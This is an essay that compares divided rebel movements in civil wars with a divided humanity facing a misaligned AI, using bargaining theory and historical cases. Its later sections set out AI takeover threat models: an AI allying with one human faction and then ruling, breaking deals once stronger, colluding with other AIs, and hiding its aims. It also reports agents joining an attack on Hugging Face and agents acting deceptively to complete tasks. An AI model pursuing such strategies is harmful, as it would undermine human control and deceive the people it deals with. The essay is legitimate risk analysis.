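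In March 1942 the Bund, a Jewish socialist party, turned down a proposal from Zionist groups for a joint fighting organisation in the Warsaw ghetto. The Germans began mass deportations on 22 July. Within two months they had sent about 265,000 people from the ghetto to the death camp at Treblinka and killed thousands more in the streets. Some 55,000 to 60,000 people remained.

Zionist youth movements founded the Jewish Combat Organisation in the first week of the deportation, and the Bund and most of the other parties joined it that autumn. The right-wing Zionists had a separate organisation, the Jewish Military Union. The two organisations never merged, but they coordinated their plans and both fought in the uprising that began on 19 April 1943. Bakke and colleagues quote the judgement that "Jewish certainty of common death" made this cooperation possible.

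That certainty came late. Until the summer of 1942, and in many cases well into it, people could believe that the Germans wanted labour and would spare those who worked. If so, an armed revolt could bring reprisals on people who would otherwise have lived. The parties disagreed about German intentions and about how much to risk, and informed people could differ on both. Once the survivors knew that Treblinka was an extermination camp, they had much less to disagree about.

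This helps reconcile Warsaw with the finding that extreme pressure divides movements. Pressure may divide people while they still have several strategies and unite them when only one is left, by which time it may be too late to win.

Because of the delay, the resistance lost most of the people who might have fought, hidden or escaped, as well as time to find weapons. When the Germans began another deportation in January 1943, fighters attacked them. The Germans stopped after about four days, having taken roughly 5,000 people. Those who remained used the next three months to dig bunkers. The Polish underground army, which had given the ghetto almost nothing, now sent more arms, though still very few. In April about 750 fighters, armed mostly with pistols, grenades and home-made bombs, began a battle that lasted nearly a month.

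It is much harder to say how many lives earlier unity would have saved. No alliance of Jewish parties could have defeated the Germans. German forces, mainly SS and police units, burned the ghetto down block by block in 1943 and could have done the same a year earlier. But the January fighting suggests that even slight resistance could interrupt a deportation, and a joint organisation in early 1942 might have persuaded more people to hide. The delay in uniting probably left people with less time and fewer chances to escape.

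### What foreign sponsors do

A common enemy gives rebel groups a reason to cooperate, but it does not stop a stronger partner from turning on a weaker one later. A foreign sponsor can sometimes prevent this. *Inter-Rebel Alliances in the Shadow of Foreign Sponsors* (Popovic 2017) covers 165 pairs of rebel groups active in the same territory at the same time between 1975 and 2009. For each year, it records whether the two groups cooperated and which states supported them.

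| Foreign support for the pair | Pairs, counted once a year | Share allied that year | Chance of an alliance for a typical pair in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 697 | 13% | under 10% |
| One group only | 122 | 21% | 15–18% |
| Both groups, different sponsors | 19 | 26% | 25% |
| Both groups, same sponsor | 147 | 58% | 50% |

Only a shared sponsor made a clear difference to whether two groups allied, compared with no support. The result for groups with different sponsors rests on just 19 observations, which is too few to rule out an effect. Groups can also ally without a sponsor, as neither had foreign support in 90 of the 206 cases in which a pair was allied. None of the ten alliances that Popovic's model was worst at predicting had a foreign sponsor, but in eight of them the two groups had compatible ideologies.

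He attributes the result to the leverage a sponsor gains by supporting more than one group. A state that supports only one may have to tolerate its disobedience, but a state that supports two can move weapons from one to the other. During the war against the Soviets, Pakistan's intelligence service divided arms among seven Afghan parties by rough percentages. It cut a party's share for not fighting enough and sent no more weapons to a party whose warehouse stayed full. A sponsor can also use this leverage to protect the weaker of two allies.

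The arrangement works only as long as the sponsor keeps paying and wants unity. Hekmatyar's and Massoud's parties both belonged to the seven-party alliance, but in 1992 they were fighting each other over Kabul. How often sponsors create alliances is also unclear. Sponsorship and alliance could be correlated because states prefer to support groups that already work together, or because groups ally in the hope of attracting a sponsor.

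Some sponsors want the rebel groups they support to stay divided. In Kashmir, Pakistan backed Hizbul Mujahideen against the Jammu and Kashmir Liberation Front, then used Lashkar-e-Taiba to limit Hizbul's power. Pakistan feared that a dominant Kashmiri organisation might make its own deal with India.

A sponsor can also deepen divisions without meaning to. In German-occupied Yugoslavia in 1941, the royalist Chetniks knew that Britain had promised to support them, while the Communist Partisans had no such promise. The British liaison officer with the Chetniks thought this worsened relations between the two groups. A group that expects foreign weapons has less need to cooperate with a rival and a better chance of destroying it.

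Rival sponsors bring their own quarrels into a war. An alliance between two Congolese rebel groups ended when Rwanda, which backed one, fell out with Uganda, which backed the other. Even agencies of the same state may back groups that fight each other. Near Aleppo in 2016, Syrian rebels supported by the CIA clashed with a force supported by the Pentagon.

Foreign support can also affect the cohesion of a single group. Schubiger cites a 2016 study by Henning Tamm as evidence that this influence is important, but notes that theories disagree on whether support helps or harms cohesion. The answer probably depends on who receives the supplies. A leader who controls all the weapons can use them to reward loyal commanders, but if a sponsor arms his deputy, the deputy has the means to leave. In Schubiger's data, groups with foreign support were not clearly more or less likely to split, as one would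 expect if both things happen.

Popovic's data also allow a rough test of the idea that a dangerous enemy brings rebels together. Groups allied more often against long-lived regimes, which he suggests they saw as a greater threat. But national income and military spending, which are at least as good at indicating a government's strength, had no clear effect. Rebels were also more likely to ally early in a war than late, so years of fighting the same enemy do not seem to bring them together.

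### Three routes to a cohesive movement

A movement can become cohesive when one organisation drives out its rival, as happened in Eritrea. During the 1970s the Eritrean Liberation Front lost one faction after another. According to Bakke and colleagues, the resulting organisations were fairly evenly matched and had no institutions linking them. Two of the factions then united to form the Eritrean People's Liberation Front, which pushed the older front out of Eritrea by the early 1980s and absorbed what was left of it.

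The war against Ethiopia did not unite the two Eritrean fronts, and their division may have hurt the rebellion. In 1977 they together held most of Eritrea but had no joint command. The next year an Ethiopian army with Soviet weapons and advisers took back most of the towns. A united movement might have lost them too, because that army was much better equipped than before. One front defeated the other in 1981 and captured the Eritrean capital, Asmara, in 1991.

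Each side in the Nagorno-Karabakh war began with militias that shared an enemy, but only the Armenians merged theirs into an army. The Armenian State Defense Committee could build on the bureaucracy of an existing autonomous region, and its forces worked closely with those of newly independent Armenia. In Azerbaijan, businessmen had raised many of the militias, and most of them cared more about the struggle for power in Baku than about Karabakh.

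The war also threatened the two sides unequally. An Azerbaijani offensive in the summer of 1992 overran much of northern Karabakh, and the Armenians who lived there could have lost their homes, while an Azerbaijani militia leader who lost Karabakh could still hope to take power in Baku. The type of war probably mattered too. Bakke and colleagues note that conventional warfare needs a central command, while guerrillas can operate separately.

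South Africa's opponents of apartheid kept separate organisations. The African National Congress (ANC), the South African Communist Party and the trade union federation COSATU began as independent bodies and formed a loose alliance during the underground struggle. They remained independent even as their memberships came to overlap and the ANC became the centre of the alliance. Only Umkhonto we Sizwe, an armed organisation that drew its first members from the ANC and the Communist Party, gave up its autonomy and became the ANC's armed wing.

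This approach avoided a war among the partners, but it did not unite all black South Africans. The Inkatha Freedom Party stayed outside the alliance, and the state's security services supported it against the ANC and its allies. Fighting between the two sides killed thousands of people. The case shows that organisations can cooperate closely without merging, but because the ANC clearly led its alliance, it does not show that several equally strong organisations could have done so.

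In each case, how far the movement united depended on something besides the enemy. The Eritreans had one group strong enough to expel the other, the Karabakh Armenians had a government and help from a neighbouring state, and the ANC and its partners had overlapping members. A group with enough force can follow the Eritrean route, but it has to fight a second war during the first. The other two routes depend on ties or institutions that a movement may not be able to build quickly, and foreign help can only partly replace them.

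### Syria's rebels and the fall of Assad

Syria's opposition began to divide in 2011, as the government intensified its crackdown. The politicians of the Syrian National Council focused on diplomacy, while supporters of the Free Syrian Army wanted more aggressive military action. Schubiger expects this kind of disagreement over how to respond to violence. Popovic puts the number of rebel groups at about 1,000 by 2017. Gulf states backed some of them but failed to unite those groups in a single alliance. The worst recorded infighting happened while the government was bombing rebel areas.

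Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the Al-Nusrah Front, the Syrian branch of al-Qaeda, which publicly broke with the parent organisation in 2016. In January 2017 it merged with several smaller groups and became HTS. That summer HTS defeated Ahrar al-Sham, its strongest rival in the north-western province of Idlib, and in January 2019 it defeated another rival, Nour al-Din al-Zenki. An administration linked to HTS then governed nearly all of the rebel-held north-west. The remaining groups there kept their names for a while, but increasingly fought under HTS's leadership in a joint command. HTS therefore combined two of the routes, first breaking its strongest competitors and later absorbing much of the rest.

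Assad was winning the war during much of this time. His forces retook eastern Aleppo in December 2016 and the rebel areas around Damascus and in the south in 2018. Rebels in Idlib fought each other even though they could see what defeat would mean for them. The defeats may have intensified the competition by crowding displaced fighters into one province.

HTS's dominance alone did not make the rebels strong enough to win. A year after HTS defeated its last major rival in Idlib, the Syrian army attacked the province with support from Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed militias. By March 2020 it had captured Maarat al-Numan, Saraqib and all of the main highway between Damascus and Aleppo. Turkish troops and then a ceasefire between Turkey and Russia stopped the advance.

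On 27 November 2024 HTS and its allies attacked west of Aleppo. Three days later they held most of the city, and on 8 December Assad fled the country. In many places his soldiers abandoned their positions with little or no fighting. Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had supplied some of Assad's best infantry. Iran could not rebuild the defence it had organised a decade earlier.

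HTS dominated Idlib in both 2020 and 2024, so its dominance cannot explain why the rebels lost in 2020 and won in 2024. But HTS had spent the years of ceasefire training its units, building drones and tightening the joint command. Comparing the two years cannot separate the effect of these improvements from that of the weakness of Assad's army and the absence of his allies. The government's collapse in twelve days suggests that its weakness mattered more, because armies that are only outfought do not usually give up a country that quickly.

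The rebels also remained divided outside the north-west. Southern fighters, many of whom had surrendered to the government in 2018, rose again in early December and reached Damascus before HTS did. The Syrian National Army, a coalition backed by Turkey, spent part of the offensive attacking Kurdish-led forces instead of Assad's. The movement that brought down the government therefore had several independent commands, although HTS started the offensive and did most of the fighting.

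HTS's strength may have mattered more once Assad had gone. It took over the ministries in Damascus within days, whereas no single group in Afghanistan was strong enough to replace the Communist government when it fell in 1992. HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025, when most armed factions agreed to dissolve into a new national army. The Kurdish-led forces in the north-east and several Druze militias in the south did not join.

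## How closely would humanity facing a misaligned AI resemble rebels facing a state?

The rebels in these wars fought human governments, but some researchers worry that humanity could face a misaligned artificial intelligence (AI), meaning an AI system that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Humanity would be divided into nearly two hundred states, many of them rivals, and into competing companies and parties within those states. This somewhat resembles a fragmented rebel movement, and the bargaining theory behind much of the research on civil war does not require the parties to be human.

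*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein 2025) explicitly compares such a conflict to civil war, but with the AIs as the rebels. It applies the bargaining model, which explains war through information and commitment problems, to AI systems of roughly human power whose goals conflict with ours. The AIs might operate inside human states with fewer rights than people, like one of two ethnic groups in the same country, and fight a guerrilla war without a government of their own.

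Humanity resembles the rebels only if AI becomes the stronger side. Goldstein thinks strategic models stop being useful if AI becomes vastly stronger, because it would lose almost nothing in a war and would have little reason to bargain. So the comparison works only while AI is stronger than its human opponents but they can still hurt it.

### Can humans copy what an AI does?

A side that starts with most of the world's resources might not need to be united. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) supposes that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size could use an analogous strategy to gain a similar amount of influence, meaning resources and power that are useful for many different goals. The name comes from board games in which an extra move never hurts, so the first player can use any strategy that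 would have won for the second.

Suppose humans control 99 per cent of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1 per cent. Humans could split into 99 coalitions, each as large as the AI and each using the AI's strategy, and on average would end up with 99 per cent of the resources. The coalitions would not have to trust one another. If all hundred parties were equally good at fighting and fought until only one was left, the AI would have one chance in a hundred of winning.

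The assumption fails if division harms humans more than it harms the AI. Each coalition may use part of its resources to guard against the others, while the AI avoids much of this if nobody yet sees it as a threat. If human resources grow by 7 per cent a year and the AI's by 10 per cent, the AI will overtake all 99 coalitions combined after about 166 years. With growth rates of 70 and 100 per cent, it will take about 28 years. But in both cases the AI is larger than any single coalition after the first year, which may be enough if the coalitions won't defend each other.

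Humans also cannot copy every strategy available to a misaligned AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that secretly prepares a biological attack. Even with help from friendly AIs, people might need months or years to develop and distribute a vaccine. Goldstein notes that biological and chemical weapons may have no effect on AI systems, in which case humans could not retaliate with them, however well they cooperated.

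In the comments on Christiano's essay, Wei Dai argued that the "assumption" is better understood as a goal to work towards. He also doubted that people could reach it, because an AI that defers to its users will also defer to their mistakes, and the users may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would learn from an even smarter system which resources are worth having. Its users would only need to want influence and want to stay in control of it.

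He did add that the assumption could fail if people gave their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. This would resemble defection, except that the defectors might not know they had changed sides.

### The conquistadors as a precedent

Christiano calculates that a party with 1 per cent of the world's resources is unlikely to take over the rest. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Daniel Kokotajlo, 2020) describes three much smaller forces that conquered large regions anyway. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he and his allies took Tenochtitlan, the capital of an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic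 ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks better weapons explain only part of the conquerors' success. He thinks they also had more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy, which helped them find local allies. By his figures, about 1,000 Spaniards joined the final assault on Tenochtitlan alongside 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors. He suggests that an AI might likewise advise one human faction, help it defeat the others and end up as the real ruler.

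Kokotajlo stresses that the conquerors, like the societies they conquered, were divided. Cortés was acting illegally and had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that came to arrest him. Pizarro ended up in a civil war against other conquistadors. Kokotajlo says the conquerors were presumably "united in the ways that mattered", but that is hard to test if the main evidence is that they won. His cases are better evidence that local divisions help an invader than that the invader has to be united.

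Some readers replied that Kokotajlo had underestimated disease. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war, and the Incas were suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos and disruption, then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says his overall opinion has not changed. Afonso's campaign supports him, since neither plague nor civil war contributed to it. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and both cases in which a small force conquered an empire involved epidemics.

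### Who was using whom in Mexico?

Historians have given Cortés's allies a larger role than Kokotajlo does. The most important were the Tlaxcalans, whose state had resisted the Aztec empire for decades. *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), by the archaeologist David Carballo, describes how the Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. The Tlaxcalans brought food, a safe base, knowledge of the country and tens of thousands of seasoned warriors. Carballo rejects both the story that a few hundred Spaniards toppled the empire and the charge that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their people.

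The historian Matthew Restall goes further, according to Cañizares-Esguerra's review (2019) of his book *When Montezuma Met Cortés*. Restall argues that the Tlaxcalans chose the Spaniards' route to the capital and were to blame for the massacre of the lords of Cholula, a city that had recently left the Tlaxcalan alliance for the Aztecs. In his account, the final siege was a war among local noble factions that the Spanish captains did not control. He considers Cortés a mediocrity whose incompetence showed in his later expeditions to Honduras and California. If he is right, exceptional cunning on Cortés's part cannot explain the conquest, though the other captains' experience might still have helped.

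Restall's book breaks with nearly all earlier histories. In the foreword to a later book, Terraciano counts it among the most impressive works published around the war's five-hundredth anniversary, which suggests that specialists take it seriously. Sources from every side are biased. HistoryNet notes that the conquistadors exaggerated their deeds and the odds against them in the hope of rewards from the Spanish crown. The Tlaxcalans later produced an illustrated history that shows a peaceful welcome instead of the first battles, because they wanted Spain to believe they had always been loyal.

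If Restall is right, the Tlaxcalans used the Spaniards at least as much as the Spaniards used them. They allied with a weak newcomer against the strongest power in the region, much as Christia would expect. They probably misjudged how the newcomer would rule. Carballo explains that empires in this region usually taxed the cities they defeated and let them run their own affairs, while Spain was beginning to impose direct control. A human faction might make a similar mistake if it saw an AI as a useful ally against a human rival it had feared for much longer.

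Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and broke their treaties. Tlaxcala's experience was more mixed. *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule* describes how the Tlaxcalans expected higher status in return for their help. For the rest of the sixteenth century, according to Carballo, they pressed for partial autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" while helping Spain in wars of conquest from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. Spain probably had more reason to honour its promises while it still needed their soldiers.

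Mexico is also an imperfect example of a divided movement, because the Tlaxcalans and the Aztecs were old enemies, not organisations with a shared cause. The same may be true of many human states, which would not become one movement just because an AI threatened them all.

### Where the two situations differ

| Feature | Rebels facing a state | Humans facing a misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Armies and institutions at the start | Mostly on the state's side | Mostly on the human side |
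| What the losers stand to lose | Usually power, sometimes their lives | Possibly the survival of everyone |
| Outside patrons | Often foreign states | None, except perhaps other AIs |
| Promises by the stronger side | Believable if it needs the weaker side or someone can enforce them | Hard to believe if AI keeps growing stronger |
| Separate deals with factions | Common | Possible, perhaps with many more parties at once |

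At the start, humans would be in the state's position. They have the armies, courts and police, and they control the power stations and data centres that AI systems need. A rebel movement usually has to build its institutions while the government tries to destroy them. Humans would only have to agree on how to use theirs, though rival governments may find that difficult.

Goldstein expects the balance to shift towards AI. More data and computing power improve AI systems fairly predictably, some abilities may appear suddenly, and AI can help to develop better AI. The result is a commitment problem, which *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) builds into a model of bargaining between humans and AI. The model draws on the mathematician John Nash's solution, in which two parties choose the agreement that makes this product as large as possible:

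(human share − human fallback) × (AI share − AI fallback)

A party's fallback is what it would get without an agreement, taking into account whatever the other side could do to it. Suppose humans and AI have 100 to divide in each of two periods, and each side's fallback is 40 in the first. Nash's solution gives each side 50. In the second period, AI has become so strong that its fallback is 85 and the human fallback is 5, so the solution gives AI 90 and humans 10.

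If humans accept both agreements, they get 60 in total. If they fight at the start, while they are still as strong as the AI, and the result lasts for both periods, they can expect 80. They therefore have a reason to fight early, although each side would get 100 if the AI could bind itself to the original terms.

This bargain can last longer if AI depends on things that only humans can supply, because it would then lose something by breaking with them. Dependence also mattered in Kenkel's model, where a ruler had less reason to keep his subjects divided if he lived off their work. Some agreements would themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein gives the example of an off switch, which would weaken an AI that accepted it, much as rebels are weakened if they disarm before the government has kept its side of a deal.

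The stakes also differ. In most civil wars the losing side's supporters live on under the winner, and a rebel group that is tired of fighting can surrender, accept an amnesty or stop. A misaligned AI with no use for people might leave them none of these choices. In that respect the Jews of Warsaw are a closer parallel than the Corsicans. But a misaligned AI could have more limited aims, and people might disagree about what its aims were until it was too late, as the Warsaw parties disagreed about German intentions.

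Rebels can often turn to a foreign state for weapons, shelter or a guarantee, but humanity would have no outside state to turn to, and the closest substitute may be another AI. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models an AI that no government can punish. In a single encounter, it would steal from people because stealing takes fewer resources than trading. But if equally strong AIs controlled areas nearby, people could threaten to leave, and the local AI might take less to keep them.

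For example, if stealing everything yielded 100 once and taking a part yielded 20 a year, the AI would gain more from restraint after five years. This incentive protects people only if they produce something the AI wants and can move to a less greedy rival. A rival AI might also prefer a weak and divided humanity, as Pakistan preferred the rebels in Kashmir to stay divided.

A state can negotiate with rebel factions separately, and an AI could do the same with governments, companies and individuals. It might be able to make thousands of different offers at once, which no government negotiator can do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) adds that human groups may distrust each other's use of AI as well as the AI itself. A government could then accept an AI's help mainly because it feared how another government would use the AI.

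Rebels also usually know whom they are fighting. If an AI hid its aims, people would see no common enemy to unite against, and a faction could make a deal with the AI without realising that the deal helped one side of a conflict.

### Would AI systems act as one?

There may be many misaligned AIs with different aims, so the adversary could be as divided as humanity. Goldstein thinks his analysis applies equally to a single powerful AI, a swarm of identical agents and a government of different ones. That is reasonable for his general argument about why war might break out. But research on rebels suggests that the number of parties and the relations among them can affect how long a war lasts and what each party gets.

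There are good reasons to expect AIs to cooperate. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that it would be rational for two AIs to work together at humans' expense if doing so made their goals easier to achieve. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, write that there is already evidence of AI agents developing collusive strategies like those seen in human markets.

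AIs might also solve the commitment problem better than rebel leaders can, using two methods that Massoud and Dostum lacked. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* discusses how tools for examining the inside of an AI system could make its commitments verifiable. Two AIs might also jointly train a successor and write their bargain into the document that sets out how it should behave. If AIs can check each other's promises while humans cannot, the AIs may find it easier to make lasting alliances with each other than with us.

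Large numbers of AI agents can act together. According to Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Cotra helped investigate the attack for a report by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research. But about 500 agents did not take part, and those that did had not necessarily formed a lasting alliance. Syrian brigades often fought side by side without merging.

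It is also unclear whether today's agents have long-term aims that could hold such an alliance together. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks, or to appear to complete them. It reported no known cases, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. The report predates the July attack, so it doesn't show what the agents involved were trying to achieve. It is some evidence that earlier agents were not already working together to seize power, but later, more capable systems may behave differently.

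Misaligned AIs might not form a unified adversary, because they may have different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) expects agents that serve different users to both cooperate and compete, much as people do. It also warns that more capable agents may solve the cooperation problems humans face, then face harder ones of their own.

*A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* compares misaligned AIs to Germany and Japan in the Second World War. Such AIs might ally out of necessity against humans and the AIs that share human aims, then probably turn on each other if they won. That fight could come too late to help humans. Afghanistan's rebel parties clashed with each other during the 1980s, but their full-scale war over Kabul began only after the Communist government had fallen.

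Rivalry among AIs before one of them wins would not necessarily help people either. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* suggests that one of two misaligned AIs might attack humans first to gain an advantage over the other. Such an attack would resemble the raids on Israel that Palestinian groups launched partly to compete with their rivals. According to *The polarity problem draft*, humanity might gain influence by joining a coalition of AIs, as small states do in alliances, or people might become civilian casualties of the AIs' war.

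Some AIs may also remain under human control while others do not, and the war would then have humans and AIs on both sides. The human side could try to split its opponents. Idowu and colleagues review how governments break up illegal cartels, including through monitoring, penalties and leniency for members who inform on the others. Leniency works much like a state's offer to a rebel faction, since each member has to worry that another will accept first.

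It may be hard to tell which AI agents are responsible for joint behaviour, and developers or the agents themselves can easily copy or modify an agent. When the Tamil Tiger commander Karuna defected, the Sri Lankan army knew whom it was protecting and which fighters he had commanded. An AI agent that accepted a deal could have many copies that did not, and humans might be unable to tell them apart.

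## Which measured effects would carry over to a divided humanity?

No government that rebels have fought could copy itself, so what holds for rebels may not hold for people facing a misaligned AI. Political scientists call this a problem of external validity, which is how far a result applies beyond the cases studied. They often neglect it. In *External Validity*, Findley, Kikuta and Denly (2021) coded more than 1,000 articles from 12 social science journals. About 65 per cent at least mentioned the problem, but very few had a discussion devoted to it.

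### How to judge whether a finding transfers

Applying a result from a sample of rebel groups to all rebel groups is generalisation. Humanity was not part of the population the sample came from, so applying the result to humanity is what Findley and colleagues call transport, which is usually harder than generalisation.

To judge either, they compare the study with its target on six dimensions: mechanisms, settings, treatments (the supposed causes), outcomes, units and time. Here is that comparison for Fjelde and Nilsson's study of infighting.

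| Dimension | Fjelde and Nilsson's study | A divided humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | Groups fight over recruits, money, territory and a place in talks | States and companies compete for chips, energy, skilled people and leadership |
| Settings | Civil wars | The whole world, with no government above the parties |
| Treatments | Drug crops, territory, share of rebel troops | Control of data centres, a lead in AI |
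| Outcomes | Clashes that killed at least 25 people in a year | Wars, but also sabotage and cyberattacks |
| Units | Rebel groups | Mostly states and companies |
| Time | 1989–2007 | Unknown future years |

Every row differs, and differences that are harmless alone can matter together. Findley and colleagues imagine a survey experiment on aid and social trust in Liberia in 2000. Its result might hold for the same experiment in 2020, or for a different measure of trust in 2000, but not for a different measure in 2020.

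They also write the problem as a sum, which in simplified form is:

estimate = effect in the target + errors within the study + error from its choice of cases + error from its choice of measures

Even a flawless study of rebels could give the wrong answer for a divided humanity, because the effect may differ in cases the study left out. This error would disappear if the study included every case its results are applied to, but it can't include a conflict that has never happened. The error would also disappear if the average effect were the same in the cases left out, but nobody can check that in advance.

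Findley and colleagues therefore advise researchers to transfer mechanisms instead of exact estimates, and to work out what each mechanism needs to operate. For example, we can predict whether a candle would burn on the Moon from the fact that it needs oxygen, but not from the share of candles that stay lit on Earth.

The same approach works for the effects researchers have measured in civil wars. In the table below, "likely" means the condition behind an effect would probably hold for a divided humanity, "conditional" means it would hold only in some versions of the conflict, and "unlikely" means it probably would not hold. These ratings are judgements, and someone who pictures the AI differently could reasonably choose others.

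| Effect in civil wars | Condition behind it | Would it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Infighting | Rivals have something to gain or fear from each other that the common enemy does not remove | Likely |
| Alliance switching | Power is balanced enough for one group's move to change the outcome | Conditional |
| Defection | A faction fears its rivals more than the enemy, and the enemy wants its help | Conditional |
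| Separate deals | Factions believe that the enemy will keep its word | Conditional |
| Failure to win | A strong challenger gains more by delaying success than it risks by failure | Conditional |
| Resistance to outright defeat | The enemy needs the population or tires of the cost | Unlikely |

### Infighting

Humans already fight each other, and a misaligned AI might not make them stop. Syria's rebels fought each other in Idlib while Assad was winning the war, and people unsure of an AI's goals would have even less reason than those rebels did to set their quarrels aside.

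Fear of a rival's growth would probably be the main cause of conflict. A state about to acquire much better AI is like a rebel group expecting a large arms shipment, and its rivals may want to act before it grows stronger. States have acted on this fear before. Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which was meant to keep Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. Because this mechanism operates among states as well as rebels, it is more likely to carry over than one known only from civil wars.

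Other reasons for infighting carry over less well. A rebel group that destroys a rival of the same ethnicity can hope to take over the rival's recruits, while a state that conquers another usually gets a hostile population. Pischedda's window of opportunity also requires a rival that a group can destroy without heavy losses, which rules out nuclear-armed states. Infighting among the strongest powers might therefore consist mostly of sabotage, cyberattacks and wars between their smaller allies. That could still waste effort and give an AI openings.

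### Alliance switching

Suppose three human blocs each have a strength of 20 and the stronger side always wins. When the AI has a strength of 10, any one bloc can beat it, so alliances among the blocs hardly matter to that contest. When the AI reaches 50, only all three blocs together can beat it, so each bloc can demand more from the others by threatening to leave. At 80, the AI is stronger than all three combined, and changing their alliances doesn't change the result.

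Alliances among the blocs matter to the contest only while the AI's strength is between 20 and 60. If its strength doubled every year, this phase would last about 19 months. If it doubled every ten years, the phase would last nearly 16 years, giving alliances far more time to form and break.

Christia used the same reasoning to expect fewer changes of alliance in wars with a strong government. Human blocs could keep switching allies over their own disputes at any stage. The balance of power would also stay unsettled for longer with several AIs of similar strength than with a single AI that outgrew everyone else.

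### Defection

Rebel factions have often defected because a stronger rebel group was trying to destroy them. A human government could be in the same position if it feared another government more than it feared an AI. The AI would also have to want the government's help. It might if it still depended on people, because a government can give it access to chips, power stations, weapons and legal authority.

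*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a precedent from eighteenth-century India. The British East India Company offered to make Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, the ruler of Bengal. He took the throne with the Company's backing, but the Company soon became the effective ruler.

When a leader changes sides, his followers may refuse to join him. In the reviews that McAllister and colleagues collected, Mampilly reports that many southern Sudanese fighters stayed with the SPLA when their own commanders defected to Khartoum, even though the fighters' ethnic groups resented the SPLA's mainly Dinka leadership. Soldiers and officials might likewise desert a government that sided with an AI against other people. The risk of desertion would restrain such a government less if AI systems could do the soldiers' and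 officials' work.

Defection is therefore most plausible early, while an AI needs human partners and some governments are desperate for protection from other governments. Later, the AI may have little reason to make the offer.

### Separate deals

According to Christia, much of Afghan politics comes down to armed groups trying to side with the winner, as long as they have a credible guarantee that the winner will not strip them of power afterwards. The need for that guarantee matters most for an AI.

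The MIRI researchers expect a superintelligence to break any deal it made while it was weaker. They argue that it probably would not value promises for their own sake, and that nobody could punish it once it was strong enough. The AI may be sincere when it makes the promise, but most adults do not feel bound by what they promised at age four, and a superintelligence might see its earlier promises the same way.

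Even an AI that could commit itself would have to prove it to people who cannot read its mind. The essay compares them to someone buying a used car that is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't. At a price of $8,000, the buyer should be at least 80 per cent sure that the car works. The dealer knows whether it works, and a clever dealer also knows which buyers can't tell.

This argument is strongest for an AI far beyond human abilities. The essay accepts that weaker AIs may keep their deals, and that many human rulers generously rewarded even foreign supporters. Goldstein notes that a rising power may have less reason to renegotiate if it trades productively with the other side.

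Deals require less trust when both sides can verify them and complete them soon. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends such deals, though it is about whether AIs could trust humans' promises, not whether humans could trust AIs' promises. A bloc might trade computing power to an AI for a medical discovery that the bloc can test at once. But nothing the AI hands over today guarantees that it will leave the bloc alone in ten years, and the computing power would make the AI stronger.

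People are tempted to sign a separate deal when they believe the adversary will keep it, even if they are wrong. Rebels can partly check this belief by watching how the government treats the first groups that sign. This would be much weaker evidence about an AI with long-term plans, because even one that meant to break every deal would have a reason to treat the first signatories well until the last one had signed. People might therefore sign separate deals as readily as rebels do, but not get the peace that some rebels got.

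Separate offers can divide parties who don't trust their opponent at all, provided someone else enforces the deal. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) models a defendant who makes separate offers to several plaintiffs when a trial has a fixed cost. Suppose two plaintiffs each have a claim worth 100, and a trial costs 120 however many of them sue. Together they would gain 80, or 40 each, but either would lose 20 by suing alone. The defendant offers the first plaintiff 41, which is more than she would get from a joint trial. The second then has no case worth bringing and will accept 1, so the defendant pays 42 in total to settle claims that were jointly worth 80.

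In Che and Spier's model, the problem gets worse as the number of plaintiffs grows, which is discouraging for a world of nearly two hundred states. But a court will make the defendant pay, while no court would have authority over humans and an AI, so without a believable promise even an offer of 41 may attract nobody.

### Failure to win

In Krause's theory, a strong challenger may sabotage a success that would leave its rival in charge. States could face the same temptation, because whoever led a successful effort to contain a dangerous AI might end up controlling the world's most powerful technology. A state in second place might also reject a pause in AI development because the pause would preserve the leader's advantage.

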